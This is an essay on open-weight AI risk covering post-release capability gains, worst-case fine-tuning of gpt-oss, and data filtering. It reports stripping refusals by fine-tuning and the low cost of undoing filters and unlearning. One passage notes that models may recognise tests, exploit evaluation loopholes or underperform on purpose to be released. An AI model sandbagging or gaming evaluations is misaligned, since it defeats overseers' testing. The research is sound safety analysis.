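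Stolen weights don't always spread as widely as released ones. An intelligence service that copied a closed model would probably keep it to itself. Fewer people could then misuse the model, but the service itself may be a dangerous user. It would also have to work out how to run the model. By contrast, LMSYS worked with Moonshot and Nvidia to prepare its software for K3, so that outsiders could run the model on release day.

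The more likely theft is, the weaker the contrast between closed and open weights. If, hypothetically, thieves had a 5% chance each year of stealing a closed model's weights, the developer would still have about an 86% chance of being able to withdraw the model after three years. At 50% a year, that chance would be about 12%, and keeping the weights closed would do little more than delay the theft. Publishing the weights reduces the chance to zero immediately.

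## How a released model becomes more capable

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it on new data, reward it for solving problems, connect it to tools, give it more computing power per answer, or train it on a newer model's answers. These methods differ a lot in cost and in what they improve. Researchers disagree about whether some of them give a model new abilities or only make it more reliable at things it could already do.

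### Compute-equivalent gain

These methods are hard to compare because researchers test them on different benchmarks. Ten more points on a maths test may be a larger or smaller improvement than ten more points on a quiz about facts. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing power used for the original training to get the same improvement. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test, and 50% when it has a web browser. If a developer would need five times as much training compute to reach 50% without the browser, the browser has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

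They took their results from papers on models of that period, such as GPT-3 and PaLM, and ran no experiments of their own. Most of the methods they studied had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training and sometimes less than 0.01%. They estimated the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, 0.01% of which is $5,000.

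A gain can also be converted into months of progress. If the training compute of the leading models grows by a factor of g each year, a gain of G is worth

months = 12 × ln G / ln g

If training compute grows fourfold a year, a gain equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute is worth about 14 months, and one equivalent to a twentyfold increase is worth about 26 months. On the test in question, the improved model would do as well as an unimproved one released that much later. These figures depend on the assumed growth rate, and growth in compute isn't the only source of progress. If better algorithms and more compute together were worth a factor of 10 each year, the fivefold gain would be worth only about 8 months.

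These figures are rough, and Davidson and colleagues don't have much confidence in any single one. A large gain on one benchmark is weak evidence of the gain on other tasks. It can also arise because extra training hardly helps on that benchmark, which makes any other improvement look enormous. Extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million in one case, and they considered some of the extrapolated estimates implausibly high. People who invent a method for improving models also tend to report the tests on which it does best. Multiplying the gains from several methods doesn't give a reliable total. Davidson and colleagues suspected that each additional method adds less, and didn't know whether the total has a ceiling.

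### Fine-tuning on new data

Fine-tuning needs examples of what the model should learn. Google researchers, for instance, trained PaLM further on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers, cleaned so as to keep the mathematical notation intact. On a difficult maths benchmark, the resulting model with 8 billion parameters did better than the original PaLM with 540 billion. Davidson and colleagues put the gain at more than 67 on that benchmark, but only about 5 on easier tests. The training was expensive for fine-tuning, at about 10% of the cost of the original training.

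Fine-tuning has become cheaper since then. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) described several reasons to expect this. One method, LoRA, trains a small set of additional numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. For GPT-3, this reduced how many numbers had to be trained by a factor of about 10,000. Researchers who combined LoRA with less precise storage of the weights needed only a fifteenth of the memory.

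People can also share the work of improving a released model. In one experiment, training on a scattered network of computers took 1.7 to 3.5 times as long as in a modern data centre, although the network's connections were 100 times slower. Researchers have also merged models that different people had fine-tuned. They combined a model trained on a language with one trained on a task, and the result could do the task in that language. If this worked on a large scale, a released model could accumulate improvements from people working separately, but Chan and colleagues called that highly speculative.

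The main limit on giving a released model new abilities is data. Training it on a million legal contracts won't teach it virology. Someone who wants to add a dangerous ability needs good examples of it, and for the most dangerous abilities these may be secret or may not exist.

### Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning needs problems and an automatic way to check the answers, but no worked examples. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes it more likely to produce answers like those that passed. The method suits maths problems with a known result and programming tasks with automatic tests.

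The best-known case appears in DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started from V3-Base, a model whose weights it had already published, and rewarded it only for correct answers and for following the required format. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. The training method then compared each answer's reward, r, with the rewards of the whole group and calculated what is called its advantage:

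advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training pushes the model towards the correct ones. If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

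The model's average score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems for strong secondary school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each problem. During training, the model's answers became much longer, and it began to go back over its steps and correct them, although nobody had shown it examples of this.

This training costs far more than a small fine-tuning run. It took 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers, some of which could be tens of thousands of tokens long. Few individuals could afford that for a model of this size. But because V3-Base was public, any company or government with enough chips could have done it without DeepSeek's help.

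Reinforcement learning works less well where a program can't check the answer. DeepSeek avoided using another AI model to judge reasoning tasks, because during long training a model can learn to get high scores from the judge without getting better at the task. The trained model also did less well at writing and general questions. If this limit persists, later training will probably improve a model's hacking skills more easily than its biology skills, because a computer can check within seconds whether code works, while checking a biological procedure usually takes weeks of laboratory work.

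### Tools and scaffolding

A scaffold often requires no training, and if its author publishes it, everyone else can use it with their own copy of the model. One scaffold that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, called LATS, lets a model try several solutions, run its code, reflect on what went wrong and return to the most promising attempt. GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed GPT-4 with a basic prompt on a programming benchmark. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken about 10 times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5. However, GPT-3.5 needed about 80 times as much compute to produce its answers with LATS as without it.

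A model also needs a little fine-tuning to use some tools. Researchers trained Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine, a translation system and other tools, for about 0.1% of the cost of its original training. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of maths and factual knowledge, but barely improved at translation, even with the translation system.

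Scaffolds can also let a model do things no bare model can, such as operate laboratory equipment. The compute-equivalent gain is undefined in these cases, because no amount of extra training would let a program that only produces text mix two liquids.

How much a scaffold helps depends on the model inside it. In 2023, researchers tested whether AI agents could copy themselves and survive without human help. The agents could find a password in a computer's files but couldn't set up a Bitcoin wallet. Small versions of Toolformer also had trouble learning to use tools, and larger models often gain more from such methods than small ones. If this pattern continues, a very large open-weight model such as Kimi K3 can be improved more after release than one that fits on a laptop.

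### More computation per answer

People can get better results from a released model by letting it write a longer chain of reasoning or make many separate attempts. A version of the programming model AlphaCode with 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem did better than a version with 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts. Davidson and colleagues put the gain from the extra attempts at more than 100. This method can also become more useful without any new invention, because the same budget buys more attempts when computing gets cheaper.

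Having a model attempt a problem many times helps only if somebody can recognise the good attempt. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), which covers 14 reasoning models, finds that longer reasoning does not yet work well for tasks that depend on knowledge. This makes sense, since thinking for longer can't supply a fact the model never learned, though it may help the model find a proof.

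Success is usually easy to recognise in cybersecurity. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how much someone could improve an open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks with very little money and no outside help. They used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which Alibaba had trained for programming, and tested it on puzzles from a hacking competition for high school students. With eight hours of computing on one H100 chip, which cost less than $36, they raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to a baseline of 58%, which implies a rate above 80%.

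Some of the improvement comes from having more chances, because the baseline counts single attempts while the best results let the model try again. The benefit also shrank as the number of attempts grew. But Wei and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple and say they explored only a small part of what an attacker could change. Their result shows that a test with one attempt per puzzle can badly underestimate a model. Real targets are harder than puzzles for teenagers, though, and many of them allow only a few attempts, so the result doesn't show that $36 turns a model into a serious hacker.

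### Learning from newer models

People can improve an older model by fine-tuning it on a newer model's answers, a method called distillation. An early example is Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that researchers trained on detailed explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. Davidson and colleagues considered this a gain of about 10, at 2.5% of the cost of the original training.

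In 2023 many researchers doubted that training a small model on a large model's outputs worked. Chan and colleagues cite some who thought it greatly improved small models, and others who thought the small model learned to sound like the large one without becoming more accurate.

The evidence for real improvement became much stronger in early 2025. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had published in September 2024. They collected 59,029 questions, used one of Google's Gemini models to generate reasoning for them, and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and free of formatting errors. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which comes to about $14 at $2 an hour per chip, the rate Hyperstack charged for running Kimi K3. The whole project cost more because the researchers also had to produce the reasoning, select the questions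 and try out alternatives. But they published the data, so anyone repeating the fine-tuning has to pay only for the training.

They also found a simple way to make the model reason for longer. When it was about to stop, their program added the word "Wait", and the model carried on. In their example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry", then rereads the word after the "Wait" and finds the third.

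The scores in the table are percentages. MATH500 has 500 competition math problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 doctorate-level science questions.

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as published | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| After s1 training | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| After s1 training, with "Wait" | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
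| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model, 32B | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

DeepSeek made the model in the last row by training an existing Qwen2.5 model on outputs from its own work on R1. It started from a different version than the s1 team did, so the first row only approximates the model's score before this training. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into Llama models. The 70-billion-parameter version scores 70.0% on AIME 2024, according to *DeepDistill* (2025). DeepSeek reports that its distilled models did better than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

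Small differences between such scores mean little. AIME has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports scores from 60% to 80% across repeated runs of DeepSeek's distilled 32B model on AIME 2024. The gap between that model's 72.6% and the 75.8% of *DeepDistill*'s own 32B model could easily be luck. The s1 result is harder to attribute to luck, because the number of solved AIME problems rose from 8 to 17 and the scores on the two larger tests also went up.

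The s1 team later improved on its result with the same Qwen models. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how s1.1 replaced Gemini's reasoning with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, which had just come out. In principle, people can repeat this whenever a better teacher model appears, improving the old weights each time without any work by the original developer.

These experiments partly support the claim that anyone could now turn Llama-3-405B into a reasoning model. Muennighoff and colleagues used Qwen models, so they did not test the claim directly, but DeepSeek's success with a smaller Llama model makes it plausible.

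Davidson and colleagues noted that distillation improves only smaller models, because it requires a better model to learn from. It can't take an old model beyond the best teacher available, so the old model remains behind the newest ones. Distillation matters more when the teacher is closed, because it can move some of the teacher's abilities into a model that nobody supervises. When the teacher is open, people who want its abilities can simply use it.

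### What later work has not yet done

These studies measure performance on maths, programming, science questions and school-level hacking puzzles. None of them shows that later work has pushed a released model past a danger threshold in hacking, biology or any other field. A model that gets better at all of these tasks may also get better at something catastrophic, but an AIME score can't show how close it is to such a threshold.

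The experiments also cover short periods. Qwen2.5 was about four months old when the s1 team retrained it, and V3-Base was about a month old when DeepSeek published R1. The argument about release depends on how much more capable a released model becomes over many years, and an early jump could be followed by steady growth or by almost none.

Reasoning training may also have been a special case. Leading open-weight models now usually come with it, so adding it to them wouldn't produce the same jump again. Davidson and colleagues made a similar point about taking a majority vote among many answers, a method so obvious that nobody may find a much better one. They expected more progress in tools, agents and training data, where they had already seen one method replace another several times. For a new release to gain as much as Qwen2.5 did, someone would have to find another method as powerful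 as reasoning training. Such a method has been found at least once, so the possibility is worth taking seriously, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often it will happen.

### Whether training adds abilities or uncovers them

The s1 training data had only a thousand examples, which is very little to learn mathematics from, and the team's own grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions correct. The training worked anyway. The model seems to have learned mainly to reason at length and check itself, using mathematics it already knew. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws this conclusion and describes the reasoning ability as latent in the pretrained weights.

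Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked the same question about reinforcement learning. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

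1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds at a task 1% of the time will probably fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Repeated attempts can therefore reveal abilities that an average score hides.

Reinforcement learning improved the models' results on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when given dozens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised the success rate of single attempts from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made good answers more frequent but did not teach the model to solve new kinds of problems. Wei and colleagues saw something similar when they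 trained their hacking model for longer on its own successes. It did better on the first attempt at the puzzles it had trained on, but its attempts became less varied, and it solved less when given many attempts.

Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems, because a model with hundreds of attempts can guess the right number. Of 25 such problems that the original model had solved in a set of school-level maths questions, 24 had at least one correct line of reasoning. The pattern was the same in programming, where passing all the tests by guessing is nearly impossible.

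The formula for the advantage helps explain this result. A model learns from a problem only if at least one of its attempts succeeds, so training mostly strengthens what the model can already do occasionally. But this limit may not be permanent. Training on easier problems might raise the chance of success on a harder one from practically nothing to one in a hundred, and then the model can start learning from the harder one too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its original abilities. The ProRL paper (2025) also reports new abilities, after longer training than usual. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would overcome the limit. Most likely, they correctly described the methods of early 2025, and later methods can overcome it.

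The same study found a different result for distillation. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than the original model, no matter how many attempts both were given. The clearest evidence that training can add new abilities therefore comes from distillation, which needs a better model as a teacher.

This dispute matters because it affects what testers could find before release. If later training only uncovers abilities, the danger was already in the weights when the developer published them, and a tester with enough attempts and a reliable way to recognise success could have found it. If later training adds abilities, testers could have found them only by doing that training themselves, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. They can't do that with training methods or teacher models that don't exist yet.

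Even if training only uncovers abilities a model already has, it can make the model much more dangerous. An amateur who can't tell good instructions from bad ones gets little from a model that is right once in a hundred attempts, but may get a great deal from one that is right half the time. Reliability matters even more in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task in about 12% of attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 99%, the model completes the task in about 82% of attempts, even though it could already do every step before the training.

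## How far testing and data filtering before release can limit later danger

A model's score on an ordinary test is a lower bound on C(r), the extractable capability at release. The true value can be much higher, because someone may later get more out of the same weights. When OpenAI gave its open-weight model gpt-oss a set of questions about creating biological threats, the model scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score was almost no evidence of what it knew. After further training, it did better on those questions than human experts.

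Worst-case testing narrows this gap. Before release, the developer modifies its own model as a hostile user might, then measures what the modified version can do. The Chinese developer Z.AI and the AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI recommend this in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The test raises the lower bound on what people could extract from the weights. The framework calls the result a tighter upper bound, but somebody else may find a better modification.

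### How OpenAI attacked its own model

In an August 2025 study, OpenAI applied a method it calls malicious fine-tuning to gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models in the gpt-oss release. The researchers imagined an attacker who knows machine learning well, can collect specialist data and has a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

The researchers tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks whether models can speed up AI research and so help improve themselves. The researchers did not train gpt-oss for this, because they thought it was far below the worrying level and that a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

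They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them. Its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA stayed about the same.

The researchers then trained gpt-oss to answer biology questions while searching the web. The questions came from public datasets and from OpenAI's own collections, including one on laboratory know-how. Early trials had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at debugging laboratory protocols, so the researchers had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

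They compared the result with o3 and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Biology test | What it covers | Tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | worse | no clear difference from any of the three |
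| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | one point better | about the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Failed experiments, based on 52 protocols that are not online | worse | clearly better than all three |

The tuned model easily handled written questions that require expertise. It overtook experts on Gryphon Free Response, where they score about 20%. It fell short of experts at debugging protocols, despite the extra training. Having the model answer a question many times and taking the most common answer didn't help.

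SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. The tuned model did about as well as o3 on these on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser. OpenAI concluded that the tuned model remained below o3 on average, and that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered. This conclusion contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

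The biology results support a narrower claim than "gpt-oss is safe". OpenAI tuned only its own model, so it underestimated what people could get from the other three models. The comparison with o3 would be more reassuring if o3 had been far below the "High" danger level, but OpenAI does not say how far below it was. A few weeks earlier, the company had begun to treat ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology.

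The cybersecurity training achieved much less. The researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text, and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The model's score on those rose slightly, possibly by chance, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, where an attacker has to carry out a sequence of steps, every model scored 0% unless it was given hints.

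The training had little to unlock, since gpt-oss had never refused a cybersecurity task. Web searches helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up too early on promising approaches, which have little to do with hacking. The researchers also trained it on successful attempts by a precursor of o3, and had it choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

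More attempts did help. The formula given earlier for the chance of at least one success in k attempts assumes that the attempts are independent, but a model tends to repeat its mistakes. OpenAI therefore used

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where a value of α below 1 means that each extra attempt is worth less. If α were 0.5, a hundred attempts would be worth only ten independent ones. From the curve that fitted its results, OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. A well-resourced attacker could afford that when searching open-source code for weaknesses on a private machine. Someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

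### The tests of Inkling

Before releasing its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, Thinking Machines ran its own evaluations and gave four outside organisations early access. One of them, FAR.AI, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another, Apollo Research, looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the models knew they were being tested.

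The company also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. It reports that these versions gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open-weight models, but it gives no scores.

This fine-tuning, which Thinking Machines presents as a way to find worst-case capabilities, is a weaker test than OpenAI's. Training a model to comply shows what it can already do once it stops refusing. An attacker might also train it on hacking puzzles or virology, and the Inkling study doesn't measure what that would add. In some cases it may add little. Most of the improvement in OpenAI's biology model came from removing refusals and from the web browser, so a compliance test with a browser would have caught much of it. But a developer can't know how much the further training would add to its own model without trying it.

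### What worst-case tests can miss

OpenAI could test gpt-oss only with the methods and models available in August 2025. It taught gpt-oss hacking using successful attempts by a precursor of o3. In April 2026, as Thinking Machines recounts, Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and had written working exploits without human guidance. People who could obtain answers from a model like that might use them to train gpt-oss further. This might not achieve much, because gpt-oss's main weaknesses were in general competence, and training on the earlier model's attempts hadn't fixed them. But the 2025 study can't settle whether training on a stronger model's answers would make gpt-oss more dangerous.

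A richer attacker could also do more than OpenAI did. The researchers say that their training sets were small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that their scaffolds were simple. Scaffolds that divide the work among several agents had already improved results in other studies. An attacker could also train the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. That would require much more training than the researchers attempted, but a government could pay for it.

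The choice of domains matters as much as the budget. Neither company reports training its model to be better at AI research or at copying itself, the abilities that matter most for an AI takeover. OpenAI did test a version of gpt-oss without refusals on AI research and found it well below "High". Concordia AI and Z.AI leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears.

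A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Concordia AI and Z.AI warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model could deliberately do badly on a test in order to be released. Worst-case training offers some protection because it rewards the model only for succeeding, which should make deliberate failure harder to keep up. But this protection covers only the skills that the developer trains.

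Developers can repeat their tests when methods improve, and Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend doing so after any important change in training methods or tools. Once the weights are public, though, developers can only use a bad result to warn defenders.

### How large the safety margin must be

A test gives a lower bound on C(r), so a developer that subtracts its test score from D(r) will tend to overestimate the safety margin, D(r) − C(r). Better worst-case tests reduce this error, but they don't show how large the margin will need to be.

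Concordia AI and Z.AI propose to judge an open-weight model by its "upper envelope", meaning what a well-resourced group could get out of it by fine-tuning. A closed model can be judged as its developer runs it, with refusals and monitoring in place. They would also set lower thresholds for open models, so a capability acceptable in a closed model may be too dangerous to publish. In their scheme, a developer should publish the weights without restrictions only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and versions stripped of refusals or tuned for harm.

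Their main reason for lower thresholds is that a release reaches everyone at once. They distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources like those of the model's developer. The host of a closed model can try to admit some of these users and exclude others. Once the weights are published, a professional team can remove the safeguards and share the modified model with people who could not have removed them themselves.

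The two proposals partly overlap. The lower threshold applies to a model's capability as released, so it already includes some margin for later tampering. A developer that has measured the capability of a heavily modified version has already accounted for much of that tampering and shouldn't count it twice. It would still need a margin for the larger number of users and the lack of monitoring.

The framework doesn't specify how much lower the thresholds should be. It calls for an overall judgment that includes how well society can withstand the harm, so the same model might be acceptable one year but not another.

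The simple model from earlier shows why a number is hard to give. Suppose again that C rises by c points a month after release and D by d. For the release to stay safe for T months, the margin must be larger than

(c − d) × T

plus any sudden jumps in capability. If C rises by 2 points a month and D by 1, five years of safety require a margin of 60 points. Allowing for one 30-point jump raises that to 90. With D at 100 on the day of release, the developer could publish only a model below 10 on that scale, and the model in the earlier example was at 60. If C kept outgrowing D forever, no margin would be enough. A fixed margin makes sense only if defences catch up or if people eventually run out of ways to improve the old model.

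The evidence on how far C can rise is mixed. The cheap s1 training more than doubled Qwen2.5's score on a maths competition within months of its release, but OpenAI's attempt to improve gpt-oss at hacking achieved very little. After seeing the results, OpenAI called this unsurprising, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to carry out tasks as an agent. A developer can therefore reduce the uncertainty by using the best known methods on its model before release, so that outsiders can't get the same gains again. But there is no good way to estimate the effect of methods that haven't been discovered yet, so nobody can currently say with much confidence how large the margin must be.

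### Keeping a capability out of the weights

If testers can't predict what people will draw out of a model, a developer can try to prevent the model from learning it at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without texts related to biological weapons. They used fairly harmless knowledge as a proxy for the dangerous kind.

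The filter first searched every document for a list of terms such as "pathogen", which flagged about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. In one version, a small AI classifier then read the flagged documents from the final stage and decided which ones to remove. A stricter version removed every flagged document. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

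WMDP-Bio, the usual test of this kind of biology, can overstate what a model knows. Each question has four options, but always picking the longest answer gets 46% right. So O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests.

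The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 documents about the missing subjects. Two passes through the documents came to 305 million tokens and about 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted substantially up to that point, and withstood more than ten times as much hostile training as models with the best safeguards added after training.

One of those later safeguards is circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It failed quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons. The same training restored none of the missing knowledge in the filtered models. This is probably because safeguards added afterwards leave the knowledge in the weights and only suppress it, so a little further training brings it back. Leading "unlearning" methods try to erase knowledge from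 a finished model, but Concordia AI and Z.AI cite work in which researchers undid them with as few as ten unrelated examples.

Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers and gave each model the relevant summary along with the question. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about biology. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the supplied information, so the two methods work better together. But no combination resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the documents.

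O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find a document with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is convincing when someone wants a single fact, but less so when a model can read hundreds of papers, combine their methods and help a beginner work out why an experiment failed.

The filter's resistance to fine-tuning also looks weaker when measured in money rather than tokens. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very many, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already has suitable data. They treat 305 million tokens as enough to recover the lost ability,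 whereas O'Brien and colleagues report resistance up to that amount, but on either reading computing power is not much of an obstacle.

Data may be a better barrier. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good training material could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert work, and that actually dangerous material would be harder to get than their proxy. But, as with retraining, only one group has to spend this money and effort if it then publishes the dataset or the altered model.

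### Larger models and stronger filters

Removing whole documents also removes harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they filtered out medicine as a stand-in and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject of biology. At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both methods had more effect on larger models. They also found filtering ten times as robust to hostile fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

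Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined data filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. They then counted how many tokens of medical articles an attacker needed to train the model on before it predicted such articles as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

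| Parameters | Filtering alone, tokens | With suppression, tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | 3 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2.09 million | 20 |

The growing ratio is encouraging, and the damage to biology was much smaller than to medicine, but the absolute numbers are less encouraging. At the largest size, an attacker could undo the filtering with 100,000 tokens, about as much text as a novel. Undoing the suppression as well took only about 0.01% as many tokens as the original training. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because predicting medical articles is a different test from answering questions about biological threats. But they show that "resistant to 300 million tokens" is a result for particular models and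 a particular test, not for filtering in general.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data, which clearly weakened the larger models on viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. They then fine-tuned the models on the removed sequences. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, regained its lost performance after 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, at a cost of about $47 to $79.

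That cost rose with model size, roughly in proportion between 650 million and 3 billion parameters. If the pattern continued, restoring a model a hundred times larger than the biggest one tested would cost less than $10,000. That is a long extrapolation from few data points, but it suggests that scale alone won't make filtering hard to reverse for someone who has the data. In this case, the data came from a standard protein database that anyone can download.

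These 2026 experiments used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance* did. So did the experiment by Roland and colleagues that Maiwald and colleagues cite, which used models of up to 5 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is about 400 times as large as the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance*. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), it is unclear whether larger models will need more extensive filtering. Larger models lose more when a subject is missing from their data, but they may also learn more from the few documents the filter misses.

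OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss shows that a developer can filter its data and get little protection. The company filtered out hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which it hadn't reduced the biology data in the same way. After training to remove refusals, gpt-oss did about as well at biology as its general ability would predict. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the data on a subject is very different from removing it. Casper and colleagues add that developers often don't publish how much data they removed, which makes it hard to learn from such cases.

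### Why hacking is harder to filter out than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents. It works badly for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text or going along with harmful requests, because these don't depend on precise facts. Dangerous biology is mostly precise knowledge. As Thinking Machines explains, much of it consists of specific findings about protocols, reagents and conditions. Nobody can work out from general principles what temperature a certain procedure needs, so a model that wasn't trained on the relevant papers lacks that information.

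Hacking depends much more on everyday programming skills. A model needs to understand how a program works both to find a flaw in it and to repair that flaw. A filter that removed enough text to prevent hacking would probably ruin the model as a programming assistant. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

The gpt-oss results also suggest that ordinary work on making the model a better assistant could make it a better hacker, if its failures at hacking came mainly from bad time management and misuse of tools. People can also train a model to hack by reinforcement learning, which doesn't need the documents that a filter removed. That method works less well in biology, where answers are slow to check, so the missing documents are harder to replace.

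Filtering therefore offers the most protection in the field where Amodei expects defences to take longest. Even there, the protection may weaken over time. Thinking Machines warns that a capable model might work out some of what the filter removed. Newer models could also write the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues, Glarou and Jaggi, and Maiwald and colleagues all attacked their models with existing texts or sequences, so their results don't show how well filtering would resist training on a stronger model's explanations. If another developer publishes a model that learned from unfiltered data, people can use its answers to fill the gaps in a filtered one, or use the unfiltered model itself.

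## Why the least cautious developer may decide for everyone

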